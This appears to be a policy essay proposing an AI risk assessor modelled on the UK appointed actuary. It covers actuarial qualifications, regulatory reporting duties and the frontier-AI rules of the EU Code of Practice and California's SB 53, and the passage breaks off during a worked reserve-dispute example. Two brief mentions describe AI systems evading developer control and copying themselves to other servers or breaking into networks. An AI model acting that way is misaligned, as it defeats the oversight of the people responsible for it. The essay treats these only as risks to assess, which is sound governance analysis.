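# The actuarial profession and the appointed actuary as a template for AI risk assessors

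## What actuaries do, and the case for AI risk assessors modelled on them

An actuary estimates the likelihood and cost of uncertain future events. Actuaries qualify through exams and experience, and belong to a professional body. Most work for insurers, pension schemes, or the consultancies that advise both. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British body, represents and regulates over 34,000 actuaries worldwide, according to its *Treasury Committee* submission on AI in financial services. In many countries, an insurer must name an appointed actuary, who values its liabilities and owes duties to both the regulator and the firm.

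Legislators in Europe and California now require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to assess the risk of very large harm from those models. Neither has settled who is competent to make these assessments. One possibility is an AI risk assessor, modelled on the appointed actuary, who would estimate and sign for a developer's catastrophe risk, though the role is so far hypothetical.

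### What an actuary produces

Suppose an insurer sells liability cover to builders. A wall built this year may crack in six years, and the lawsuit may take another three. The insurer has the premiums now, but before it can declare a profit, someone has to say how large its reserve should be, which is the amount it sets aside for the claims it expects to pay.

By the end of the first year the insurer has paid £2 million on these policies. Its records show that in earlier years it had, on average, paid 20% of the eventual total by this point. So the total should come to about £2 million ÷ 0.20 = £10 million, with £8 million still to pay. But the 20% is only an average. In the slowest year on record the share was 16%, and in the fastest it was 25%. Those shares give totals of £12.5 million and £8 million, and so a reserve anywhere between £10.5 million and £6 million. (The figures are invented.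 The method is a bare version of the chain ladder, a standard actuarial technique.)

The next step takes judgment rather than arithmetic, because the old percentages may no longer apply if, for example, the insurer has started covering tower blocks or the courts have become more generous. The actuary has to decide how far to move the figure, write down why, and say how sure the result is. The work often ends with an actuarial opinion, a signed professional statement on whether the reserve is reasonable. Actuaries deliberately use "reasonable", which is a weaker word than "correct".

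The actuary's signature matters because the insurer's managers have an interest in keeping the reserve low. Every pound they take off it adds a pound to this year's profit before tax, and a shortfall may not show for a decade.

### What the law asks of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* includes the Code's own caveat that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's provisions on risk are in its safety chapter, which is available in English on the Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

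Two of those provisions come close to actuarial work, which involves describing how a loss could happen and then quantifying it. Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which the Code's glossary defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Measure 3.4 requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

Measure 3.4 doesn't require numbers. It accepts a probability distribution or a purely qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical". Both measures require techniques that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists and finds no consensus on what the state of the art in this field is. *Open Problems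 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus, and adds that emerging safety practice at the frontier often departs from established risk management. Without a consensus on which methods are best, the requirement leaves the choice to the company.

An appendix to the Code lists indicative qualifications for the teams that run model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do: a PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. There is no such list for the people who turn the test results into a risk estimate. Estimating risk takes a different skill, because someone who knows that a model can help with a step in making a pathogen may still not know how many people will try to make one, how many will succeed and how many people will die as a result.

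Measure 8.1 of the Code contains the nearest thing to an appointed actuary. A company can satisfy the measure partly by making a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments. That executive must not also run research or product development, which gives the post some separation from the business. But the measure does not require the executive to pass an examination, and it creates no personal duty to the regulator.

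California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

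- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess their own danger thresholds, and they must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

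The section that contains these duties prescribes no method of assessment and no qualification for the assessor, and the definition of catastrophic risk gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". Developers must disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, but they could apparently comply by reporting that they involved none. Legislators chose this approach. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and a California State Assembly committee analysis calls the approach very light-touch. One draft would have added yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give what another California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The lack of prescribed standards fits poorly with the Act's own findings, which call for "standardized"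 reporting. If every company picks its own thresholds and method, a regulator can't compare one company's "low risk" with another's.

SB 53 forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. When someone complains about an actuary's estimate, the profession can judge it against written standards. A court deciding whether an AI developer's estimate was reasonable would have few such standards to consult.

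### The case in four premises

The argument for filling these gaps with something like the actuarial profession runs as follows.

1. The task is to estimate future harm, not to check past statements.
2. Actuaries have made estimation of that kind an accountable profession.
3. What makes it accountable (examinations, a statutory office, standards for models, discipline) can move to AI.
4. Specialists can estimate AI catastrophe risk well enough for a signature to mean something.

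If all four hold, a legislature looking for a model should start with the appointed actuary. The more familiar model is the financial audit, in which an independent accountant checks whether a company's financial statements follow stated accounting rules in all material respects.

The wording of the laws partly supports the claim that the task is estimation. Measure 3.4 requires estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which lie in the future and cannot be looked up in records. But the same laws also create plenty of checking work. The Code requires companies to review whether they followed their own frameworks and to record where they did not, and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An auditor could do this checking, so the actuarial template fits only the estimation, which is probably the harder part of what the laws require.

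*AI and the Actuary of Tomorrow*, Divine's feature for the magazine of the American Academy of Actuaries, supports the claim that actuaries have made estimation accountable. Before the Academy was founded in 1965, actuaries in the United States did not have to meet any standards to practise, according to Tom Wildsmith, a former president of the Academy. The profession then created standards of practice, a code of conduct, qualification rules and a disciplinary board. Lisa Slotznick, the Academy's president when Divine interviewed her, contrasted actuaries with data scientists, who may have an employer's code of conduct and can be sued, but have no profession-wide body that can discipline them.

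This account comes from the profession's own magazine, and Divine admits that it may seem self-serving. The rules clearly exist, but it is less clear whether they constrain actuaries in practice or improve their estimates. Dorothy Andrews, an actuary at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, told Divine that insurance pricing used to rely heavily on judgement. Two actuaries could classify the same risk differently, and it was sometimes hard to trace why one of them had chosen an assumption. An accountable profession can tolerate disagreement between experts, but untraceable reasoning is a more serious problem because nobody can hold an estimator to account for reasoning they cannot reconstruct.

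The American history is mildly encouraging for moving the apparatus to AI, because people built most of it deliberately and within living memory. However, they built it for an occupation that already existed and already had employers. AI risk estimation has few practitioners. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that useful estimates need people who know both a field such as cybersecurity and the state of AI development, and that such people are rare. There are even fewer employers. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, that it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. An actuary who falls out with one insurer can find another, but an AI risk assessor who refuses to sign for one frontier developer may have only a dozen other places to apply, and all of them will know about the refusal.

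The case depends most on the premise that specialists can estimate the risk well enough, which is also the premise with the least support. Jackson and colleagues point out that an actuary can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the sceptical case about human extinction, which is especially hard to forecast from data. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An event of that size would probably have more precursors to learn from, so the objection may be weaker there, though how much weaker is an empirical question.

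An assessor's signature could certify that the risk estimate is about right, or only that a competent person reached it by a defensible method and disclosed its weaknesses. The second is nearer to what an actuary means by "reasonable". It is much easier to achieve, and it still has some use because it gives a regulator someone to question. But a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model needs to know how large the risk is, and an uninformative estimate won't provide that even if the procedure was careful.

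### Who has proposed it

A web search found no published plan to put actuaries, or an office modelled on the appointed actuary, inside a frontier AI developer, although it could easily have missed one. Several proposals are similar in different ways.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the specialists in the 2026 workshop looked for institutions to copy and named insurers, Underwriters Laboratories (an American product-testing company) and standards bodies like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as organisations that combine technical expertise with standardised evaluation. For pooling the estimates of many groups, they pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but noted that governments put pressure on it and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. They also held that the same organisation should not both serve a developer and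 later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the baseline risk models and outsiders to challenge them. Insurance companies divide work in a similar way, but the specialists' examples are all organisations and do not include the idea of one named person who signs and can lose the right to sign.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes having investors price the risk through catastrophe bonds for AI, on which they would earn interest but could lose their money if a disaster occurred. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. A standardised, independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" would set the surcharge, much as credit ratings do for debt. Compiling that index would overlap considerably with the AI risk assessor's job, but the index would score a developer's safety posture and controls, not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.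 *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes standing supervisors who watch a company over time and can threaten deeper investigation. They would answer only to the state, whereas an appointed actuary answers to both the insurer and the regulator.

Actuaries often write about AI, but mostly about how insurers and banks should use it. Divine reports that automation at the insurer Allstate has cut the time actuaries spend preparing some rate filings by 70%. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *It's still not magic* (2026) offers a framework for AI risks within financial services, Australia's Actuaries Institute has addressed the same firms, and Nibbelin's *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance* covers a seminar session on AI in insurance operations. In all of this work, AI is a tool and the actuary answers for an insurer's use of it. An AI risk assessor would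 instead assess losses caused by the AI model itself. Skill at supervising pricing software is weak evidence that an actuary could estimate the chance of an AI-enabled attack.

A few actuaries have looked beyond insurance. In *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance*, Bhattacharyya (2025) cites the profession's habits with risk, models and codes of conduct, and wants it to shape AI adoption "in insurance and beyond". She is writing about the governance of organisations that use AI, chiefly insurers, and proposes no statutory office and no catastrophe estimates. Byrne and Davis (2024) gave a talk, *AI : X-Risk*, to fellow members of the British institute about extinction risk from AI, expressing their individual views.

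*Actuarial Judgment Elevated*, written by an actuary in The Actuary Magazine, makes the boldest claim for the profession. It treats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that AI systems may pursue objectives that differ from what humans value as a description of model risk, which it says actuaries are "uniquely equipped to manage". In insurance, model risk usually means that a formula is wrong or that someone relies on it where it doesn't apply. An AI system with the wrong objectives might also copy itself to another server or break into another company's network, which a faulty pricing formula can't do, so the claim that actuaries are equipped to manage both kinds of risk needs a separate argument.

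## How actuaries qualify: examinations, experience and practising certificates

In Britain, an actuary must meet two requirements before taking the most senior statutory posts. The first is Fellowship of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), which takes years of examinations and recorded work. The second is a practising certificate, a renewable permit for particular roles. If AI risk assessors are to be accountable in the way actuaries are, they will need some version of both requirements, because a signed assessment gives little assurance if anyone can sign it.

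### Becoming a Fellow

The IFoA's *Qualification Handbook 2025 / 2026* (2025) requires thirteen subjects in four groups:

- Core Principles, seven subjects: statistics, risk modelling, financial mathematics, economics and business.
- Core Practices, three subjects: solving practical problems, building and documenting a model, and explaining results to people without technical training.
- Specialist Principles, two subjects from a choice of ten, such as pensions, life insurance or pricing for general insurance.
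- Specialist Advanced, one subject from a choice of seven, including a research dissertation.

A person becomes an Associate, and counts as a qualified actuary, after completing the first ten subjects, two short courses on professionalism and 24 months of recorded work. Becoming a Fellow also requires the last three subjects and a total of 36 months of recorded work.

Three years is the minimum, and most people probably take longer. The IFoA recommends study hours for each subject, from 60 for communication to 400 for actuarial practice, for a total of 2,260 before the advanced subject. Someone who studies ten hours a week for 45 weeks a year would need about five years, assuming they never fail a paper. A relevant degree shortens this. One student in the IFoA's *Qualify and learn* was exempted from six of the seven Core Principles through university courses, which removes roughly half the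 hours.

Candidates often fail papers. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), which qualifies American actuaries in property and liability insurance, publishes its results for every sitting. In summer 2026, 236 of the 509 candidates for its first modern statistics paper passed, or 46.4% (CAS, 2026). Exam 5 covers pricing and the estimation of unpaid claims, the work described in the builders' insurance example above. Its pass rate was 38.4% in spring 2025 and had ranged from 28.9% to 60.2% since 2017 (CAS, 2025). These rates show that the papers are selective, but they are not evidence that people who pass go on to estimate better than people who fail.

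The examiners expect candidates to do more than recall material. The Actuaries Institute's *Innovation and Progress* (2025) reports that many unsuccessful students in Australia seemed to know their subjects but struggled to address the specifics of the questions.

The 36-month work requirement is lighter than its length suggests. Students must log at least three credits and two hours of formal learning a year. For each record, the student must describe a task in up to 250 characters and what they learned from it in 600 to 1,024, and discuss the record with a supervisor or line manager before submitting it. The IFoA audits the logs, may contact the supervisor, and can disallow a year's experience if a student won't correct a poor record.

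### The practising certificate

A Fellow needs a practising certificate before becoming, for example, chief actuary of an insurer, scheme actuary to a defined benefit pension scheme, or the person who signs the actuarial opinion for a syndicate at the Lloyd's insurance market. The IFoA's *Practising Certificates Handbook* (2026) lists seven such roles.

Applicants must have completed a workshop for the role within the previous two years. They then explain, with an example for each, how they meet a list of competencies grouped under five headings: communication, leadership, professionalism, knowledge and technical skill. The examples can come from outside the work that the certificate covers, including from volunteering. Applicants must also disclose anything that bears on their suitability, such as a criminal conviction, an insolvency or an adverse finding by a regulator. A panel of experienced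 actuaries considers each first application without seeing the applicant's name. An interview is possible but not compulsory.

The certificate lasts 12 months and costs £1,140. Holders can renew it two years in a row by declaring that they still meet the criteria, but at every third renewal they must demonstrate it again. Anyone who renews even a day late must resign the post until they receive a new certificate. Holders must also complete 30 hours of continuing education a year, double the ordinary requirement, and the extra 15 hours must be technical and relevant to the role. Those whose employers belong to an IFoA quality scheme follow the employer's own policy instead. One Fellow says in the IFoA's *Professional standards* that they saw continuing education as "a tick box exercise" before an IFoA discussion session.

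The IFoA can revoke a certificate, normally because of a material concern about the quality of the holder's work. It must give written reasons, and the holder has 30 days to appeal. A disciplinary finding can also lead to a certificate being suspended or withdrawn.

The IFoA rarely refuses a practising certificate. McGowan (2025), in *Annual Report of the Practising Certificates Committee*, counts 1,098 certificate holders. In the year to September 2025 the IFoA declined nine applications, attached conditions to three certificates and received no appeals. Holders have to renew annually, so the refusal rate must be around 1% or lower. That could mean the checks are weak, or that people who would fail don't apply.

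### What these credentials certify

A credential can certify that someone knows the accepted methods, has good judgement in a particular role, or is fit to be held to account. The actuarial examinations mostly test knowledge of methods. The advanced papers, which last 3 hours and 20 minutes under the IFoA's *Assessment Regulations*, also test judgement to some extent, since candidates have to analyse complex scenarios and recommend a course of action. But they don't test how candidates would handle pressure at work, such as from a finance director who wants a lower number.

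The certificate is supposed to cover judgement under that kind of pressure, and its competencies include challenging a board and standing behind one's advice. McGowan notes that the scheme primarily assessed technical experience before 2022, so the change was an improvement. But the evidence is still largely the applicant's own account, and the IFoA states that awarding a certificate is not a statement that the holder is competent for any particular post. It leaves that decision to whoever makes the appointment and, in some cases, to the financial regulators.

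The two professionalism courses take at most 13 hours in total, and the first tests students with multiple-choice questions and a 60% pass mark. No course could do much more to make actuaries accountable. Their accountability comes from membership, which brings a code of conduct, a disciplinary scheme and a certificate that the holder can lose. But this system depends on a voluntary arrangement between the profession and the Financial Reporting Council, the UK body that oversees accountants, auditors and actuaries. The government had planned to put actuarial regulation into statute but decided against it in late 2025. The IFoA, which had lobbied against the plan, calls the decision "a positive outcome" on its *Professional standards* page.

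Neither Fellowship nor a practising certificate requires a comparison of an actuary's past estimates with what later happened. Insurers can partly tolerate this omission because claims eventually expose a bad reserve. The omission would be worse for AI risk assessors, who might work for a whole career without seeing the catastrophe whose probability they signed off on.

### Could a syllabus for AI keep up?

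Examiners can mark an answer only if they agree on what a good one looks like. The IFoA publishes set reading so that students, tutors and examiners share an understanding of what each paper demands. AI risk assessment has no agreed methods for such reading to cover. Examiners could ask candidates to criticise several rival methods, as in a philosophy paper, but that would certify their skill at arguing rather than at estimating risk. Choosing one method early and examining everyone on it might be worse than having no examination, because every assessor would then overlook the same risks, and a regulator comparing their reports would wrongly take their agreement as independent confirmation.

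Actuarial bodies have not tried to write a syllabus for AI risk assessors. None of the thirteen subjects on the IFoA's route is devoted to AI. The IFoA's *Regulatory Board Report 2023–2025* records a February 2024 review of how actuaries use data science and AI, which found that fast-moving techniques were altering old risks and creating new ones. In November 2024 the board approved updated guidance on members' professional obligations when they do this work. Both the review and the guidance concern actuaries who use AI. In Australia, the Actuaries Institute's *Resilience and Progress* (2026) reminds students that AI tools aren't available in Fellowship examinations and tells them to practise extended writing without help.

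The speed of AI progress is the other obstacle. The length of task that AI systems can do, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The IFoA publishes each syllabus in April for the following year's papers, which candidates sit in April and September, 12 to 17 months later. At Anthropic's rate, task length would grow 8-fold to 19-fold between the syllabus and the examination. Over the 36 months of work experience, it would double nine times, growing about 500-fold. That last figure assumes the trend continues for longer than anyone has measured, so it shouldn't be taken literally. But even if the trend slowed to one doubling a year, task length would grow 8-fold over those 36 months.

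How much this matters depends on which part of the assessor's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose (with invented figures) that 200 groups a year try a certain kind of cyberattack and 1% succeed, which gives two successful attacks a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 4%, the estimate becomes eight. The assessor needs a new input, but the method of multiplying attempts by success rate still works. It fails only when the model changes the structure of the problem, for instance by starting attacks that no human group decided to make. An assessor who counted only attempts by human groups would miss those attacks, and training in arithmetic would not reveal the error.

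This suggests examining candidates on knowledge that goes out of date slowly. The syllabus would include probability, statistics and expert elicitation, which is a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists. Candidates could also make scored forecasts, which actuarial examinations don't include. They would give probabilities for a few hundred questions that resolve within months, and the examiner would average (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This average is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the score penalises overconfidence heavily. A good score on everyday questions would be only weak evidence of skill with one-in-a-thousand events, but the test would identify people who can't forecast at all.

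The IFoA grants exemptions from some exams for other professional qualifications and some degrees, provided the award is less than five years old. For its banking specialism, candidates study and sit the papers with the Actuarial Society of South Africa, and the IFoA recognises the pass. A body for AI risk assessors could likewise recognise passes in the actuaries' statistics papers and another organisation's cybersecurity papers. The IFoA recommends 450 hours of study for its two statistics subjects, which would take an experienced evaluator of AI models about a year of evenings. The five-year limit on exemptions would have to be much shorter for anything specific to AI models.

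The fast-changing part of what AI risk assessors must know could go into the certificate requirements, which are easier to amend than a syllabus. Collective defined contribution pensions, a recent type of scheme in Britain, have their own certificate, and the IFoA's *Changes and amendments to the Practising Certificates Scheme* records a revision of its competencies in June 2026. In April 2024 the IFoA stopped requiring a certificate for actuaries who review life insurers' work. It normally gives at least three months' notice of changes, and AI capabilities change at close to that pace. An annual renewal with a new technical test might keep assessors reasonably current, although the IFoA's annual renewals include no such test.

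The certificate also suits small numbers better than the examinations do. Exam 5 had 885 candidates in one sitting. A regime that covers perhaps a dozen frontier developers might need a few dozen assessors. An examination board could not set a stable pass mark with so few candidates, but a panel could interview them all. Thirty-five volunteer actuaries, one lay member and a small staff run the IFoA's whole certificate scheme.

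The panel would be hard to fill. The IFoA can hide applicants' names and remove panel members with a conflict of interest because it has thousands of Fellows to draw on. Reviewers of AI risk assessors would recognise many applicants from their examples alone, and many reviewers would have worked for the same few developers, or hope to. The first panels would probably have to come from universities, government institutes and insurers, whose staff are more independent but know less about what the newest models can do.

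## The appointed actuary: a company post with duties to the regulator

A practising certificate only makes an actuary eligible for the post of appointed actuary. Insurance law creates the post and gives its holder rights to information and duties to the regulator that most employees don't have. The insurer still chooses and pays the actuary, and can dismiss them.

British insurers answer to two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, monitors whether they can pay claims, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) monitors how they treat customers. Both have rules about actuaries.

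### How Britain created the office

*The Regulatory Role of the Actuary* (Daykin 2011, first printed in 1999) dates the regulatory role of actuaries in Britain to an 1819 law on friendly societies, which were clubs whose members insured one another. At least two people known as professional actuaries or as skilled in calculation had to approve a society's tables and rules.

Life insurers did not have to appoint an actuary until much later, when the *Insurance Companies Amendment Act 1973* gave every company selling long-term insurance (mostly life insurance) one month to do so. A 1974 Act repeated the duty and gave the company 14 days to tell the government whom it had chosen.

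The profession filled in much of the detail. In May 1975 the two bodies that later merged into the IFoA issued a guide for appointed actuaries. In Hansard (1977), the record of Parliament, a trade minister commends the guide to chief executives and stresses the actuary's need for access to information. *The Appointed Actuary* (2014), the online edition of a 1989 paper, describes the result as part government supervision and part self-regulation that had grown up "by custom and practice".

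Parliament extended the idea to pensions in the Pensions Act 1995. Defined benefit schemes, which promise a pension set by a formula, had to appoint a Scheme Actuary with what Daykin calls a "statutory whistle-blowing role".

The insurance post changed after the insurer Equitable Life closed to new business. In March 2004, Lord Penrose's inquiry suggested that both the regulatory system and the profession had relied too much on the appointed actuary (Society of Actuaries, 2012). At the end of that year, two posts replaced the single one, according to the IFoA's *APS L2* (2014), a professional standard for life insurance actuaries. An actuarial function holder advised on whether the insurer could meet its liabilities, and a with-profits actuary advised on policies that pay bonuses at the insurer's discretion.

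The present arrangement dates from January 2016, when the EU's Solvency II regime for insurers took effect. Britain has kept the regime, in amended form, since leaving the EU. Each insurer under it must have an "actuarial function", and the PRA's *Chief Actuary* rule gives that title to the person responsible for the function. The requirement covers both life insurers and general insurers, such as the builders' insurer in the earlier example. Insurers that have with-profits policies also need a with-profits actuary. The smallest insurers fall outside Solvency II, but under the PRA's *Non-Solvency II Firms* rules they must still appoint an actuary for any long-term business.

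So "appointed actuary" is no longer the usual legal title in Britain, although the office survives under other names.

### Who gets the post

The insurer picks its Chief Actuary and with-profits actuary, but each appointment needs the PRA's approval, as the FCA's *SUP 4 Actuaries* explains. Either the PRA or the FCA can disqualify an actuary who fails in a statutory duty. Under the PRA's *Actuaries* rules, an insurer without enough in-house expertise must appoint an outside actuary. If that post or the with-profits post stays empty for 28 days, the PRA may choose someone, and the insurer has to pay them.

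The rules do not require the top actuary at a large British insurer to belong to the actuarial profession. The FCA requires a with-profits actuary to be a Fellow, but exempts Solvency II insurers from that rule when they choose a Chief Actuary. For the actuarial function, the PRA asks for people who know actuarial and financial mathematics and can demonstrate relevant experience with the applicable professional standards. The IFoA requires a practising certificate, but only of its own members. The need for PRA approval probably keeps out most people without actuarial training. But someone from outside the profession would also be outside its disciplinary scheme, which is one of the sources of accountability cited in the case for using actuaries as a template.

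The independence rules allow the actuary to have a financial stake in the company. An insurer must take reasonable steps to ensure that its actuary is not also its chairman or chief executive, and does no other work that creates a significant conflict of interest. A with-profits actuary cannot sit on the board either. But FCA guidance treats profit-related pay and share options as a conflict only if they are disproportionate or exceptional compared with those of equally senior colleagues.

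PRA rules on pay are somewhat tighter. An actuary's bonus must not depend on the performance of the units the actuary checks, and the insurer must defer a substantial part of any bonus for at least three years. The bonus can still reflect the results of the whole company, so the Chief Actuary of the builders' insurer could own shares that rise in value when the reserve falls.

### What the actuary can demand and must produce

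Section 341 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives an appointed actuary a right of access "at all times" to the insurer's books, accounts and vouchers. The actuary can also require the insurer's officers to provide any information and explanations the actuary reasonably considers necessary. Section 346 covers people who give false or misleading information to an auditor or actuary. The FCA's *SUP 3.6 Firms' cooperation with their auditors* warns that knowingly or recklessly giving an auditor such information can be an offence.

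The FCA requires insurers to volunteer relevant information to their with-profits actuaries, because a right to ask is of limited use to an actuary who is unaware of, say, a new business plan. Insurers must also provide enough staff time and data, and let the actuary address the board directly on request.

In return, the PRA requires the actuarial function to give the board a written report at least once a year. The report must set out the work done, identify any deficiencies and recommend remedies. The function must also:

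- explain how uncertain the reserve estimate is, and how far it would move if the main risks changed;
- state any concerns about whether the reserve is adequate;
- give opinions on the insurer's underwriting policy, which determines what risks it accepts and at what price, and on its reinsurance;
- compare past estimates with what later happened, and use the results to improve current ones.

The profession's credentials don't require any such comparison, and the last duty partly makes up for that. It makes the check part of the appointed actuary's job, which comes with access to the claims data.

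Most of this goes to the board. A with-profits actuary also writes to policyholders every year about whether the insurer took their interests into account in a "reasonable and proportionate manner" when it used its discretion.

None of these duties lets the actuary set the reserve. The rules for smaller insurers explicitly require the board to determine the methods and assumptions after taking the actuary's advice, and the actuary then calculates the reserve on that basis. The actuarial function has a stronger position at larger insurers, where it must ensure that the methods are appropriate, but the board remains ultimately responsible for compliance. The actuary cannot veto the accounts or the sale of new policies, but can make sure that the board, and in serious cases the regulator, hears an objection.

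### What the actuary must tell the regulator

Under section 342 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an actuary who gives information or an opinion to a regulator doesn't breach any duty, including a duty of confidentiality to the insurer. The protection applies only if the actuary learned of the matter in the role of actuary, acts in good faith, and reasonably believes that the information is relevant to the regulator's functions. It applies whether or not the regulator asked.

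The section also allows the Treasury to turn permission into an obligation, which it did in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Actuaries) Regulations 2003*. Since 1 September 2003 an actuary has had to report on reasonably believing that any of these holds:

- the insurer has breached a relevant legal requirement, or may have, and the breach may be of material significance to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers;
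- the matter may be of material significance in judging whether the insurer meets the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards for being authorised to do business;
- there is a significant risk that the assets behind long-term policies are or may become too small to cover the liabilities;
- there is a significant risk that the insurer is not taking long-term policyholders' interests into account in a reasonable and proportionate way, or will not.

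APS L2 explained how the IFoA interpreted these regulations. Actuaries did not have to prove that a problem existed or investigate beyond their normal work. They had to report a problem even if the insurer had already fixed or reported it. A new actuary had to report matters that a predecessor had decided not to report, if they were still significant. Depriving the actuary of information or resources was itself likely to be reportable.

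The IFoA withdrew APS L2 on 23 January 2026, but the legal duties remain in force. The IFoA's *Actuarial Profession Standard (APS) L2 is being withdrawn* (2025) explains that the standard only summarised duties found elsewhere, and that no significant issues had arisen in this area since its introduction in 2011. That record could mean either that actuaries reliably report problems or that they rarely do and nobody found out.

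The duty works best where other rules are precise. An actuary can recognise a breach of solvency rules because those rules prescribe how to value liabilities and how much capital to hold. The European and Californian AI laws described earlier prescribe no method for estimating catastrophe risk, so a breach would be harder to recognise and report. The "significant risk" conditions don't require a breach, but the actuary must still decide how much risk is significant. Under APS L2, unless the regulator had set a measure, the actuary was normally expected to report any material deterioration from the previous level. That requires an actuary to judge whether a risk has grown, which may be easier than judging its absolute size.

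### What happens when the actuary leaves

The FCA's *SUP 4.5 Provisions applicable to all actuaries* makes it harder for an insurer to get rid of a troublesome actuary quietly. An actuary who is removed, resigns early or is not reappointed must notify the regulator without delay. The actuary must also tell the regulator anything it ought to know about the departure, or state that there is nothing to report.

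A departing actuary therefore can't stay silent, even if the insurer offers a generous payoff for doing so. The actuary has to either disclose the dispute or falsely tell the regulator that there is nothing to disclose. The protection in section 342 continues after the appointment ends.

The PRA has a similar rule for external and with-profits actuaries, and requires the insurer to give its own reasons for the vacancy. That part of the PRA's rulebook doesn't cover an in-house Chief Actuary, but the FCA's rule does. Neither set of rules requires an insurer to get the regulator's consent before dismissing its actuary.

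### Canada, Australia and the United States

Daykin notes that several other countries have introduced their own versions of the appointed actuary. They differ in what reaches the regulator and when.

| Country | Main rules | What reaches the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Insurance Companies Act | A report of serious financial problems, if management does not take suitable action; a written statement of reasons from an actuary who resigns or loses the post |
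| Australia | Prudential standard CPS 320 | A yearly report by the actuary on the insurer's financial condition |
| United States (property and liability insurers) | State regulators' instructions for annual statements | A signed opinion on reserves every year; notice within five business days when the insurer replaces its actuary, then a letter about any disagreements in the previous 24 months |

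In Canada the actuary goes to management first, and to the regulator only if management fails to act. This lets the company correct an honest mistake, but it also gives the company time before the regulator hears of the problem. The British regulations contain no such waiting period. When an actuary leaves, the American instructions require the insurer to describe any disagreements and ask the former actuary to confirm or dispute the account, so the regulator can compare the two versions. The British rule relies more on the actuary's judgment of what the regulator ought to know.

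### How the office differs from similar roles

The Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *Whistleblowing* (2019) describes two Irish laws then in force. The general whistleblowing statute did not require workers to report anything, but it protected those who chose to, with compensation of up to five years' pay for unfair dismissal. A separate law required people in financial posts that need the central bank's approval to report suspected breaches, unless they had a reasonable excuse, such as that someone else had already disclosed the information. An actuary under such a duty can tell a chief executive who calls reporting disloyal that the law requires it.

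The office is closer to that of an internal risk officer. The PRA requires an insurer to have both a risk-management function and an actuarial one, and both must promptly report major problems to the board. According to Insurance Insider's *Chief actuary will be second line of defence*, the PRA put the chief actuary in the "second line of defence", which usually means the staff who check the parts of the business that take risks. Risk officers may also owe duties to the regulator. APS L2 mentioned a separate reporting requirement in the regulators' code for approved persons, a group that included non-actuaries. The actuary differs from risk officers in having a statutory right to information, explicit legal protection for reports to the regulator and a duty to account for leaving. The EU's AI Code of Practice provides none of these for its chief risk officer.

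An actuary takes on the statutory duties by being appointed to the post, whether as an employee or an outside consultant. A consultant who does the same calculations without being appointed does not have those duties. For example, an actuary who helps an insurer's auditors is not appointed to act for the insurer, so the FCA's chapter on actuaries doesn't apply. APS L2 stated that such an actuary had no duty to report matters directly to the regulator, because that duty fell on the auditor.

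### A disagreement over a reserve

Suppose the Chief Actuary of the builders' insurer recommends the £8 million reserve from the earlier example. The chief executive prefers £6 million, the figure based on the fastest year on record, and argues that the claims team now settles cases sooner.

Suppose the insurer has assets of £10 million and must hold at least £3 million more than its reserve. With a £6 million reserve it has £4 million to spare and passes. With an £8 million reserve it has £2 million and fails. (These figures are invented, and real capital rules are more complicated.)

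1. **Check the claim.** The actuary uses the right of access under section 341 to examine the payment records, and requires the head of claims to explain any change in speed. Suppose the records show none.
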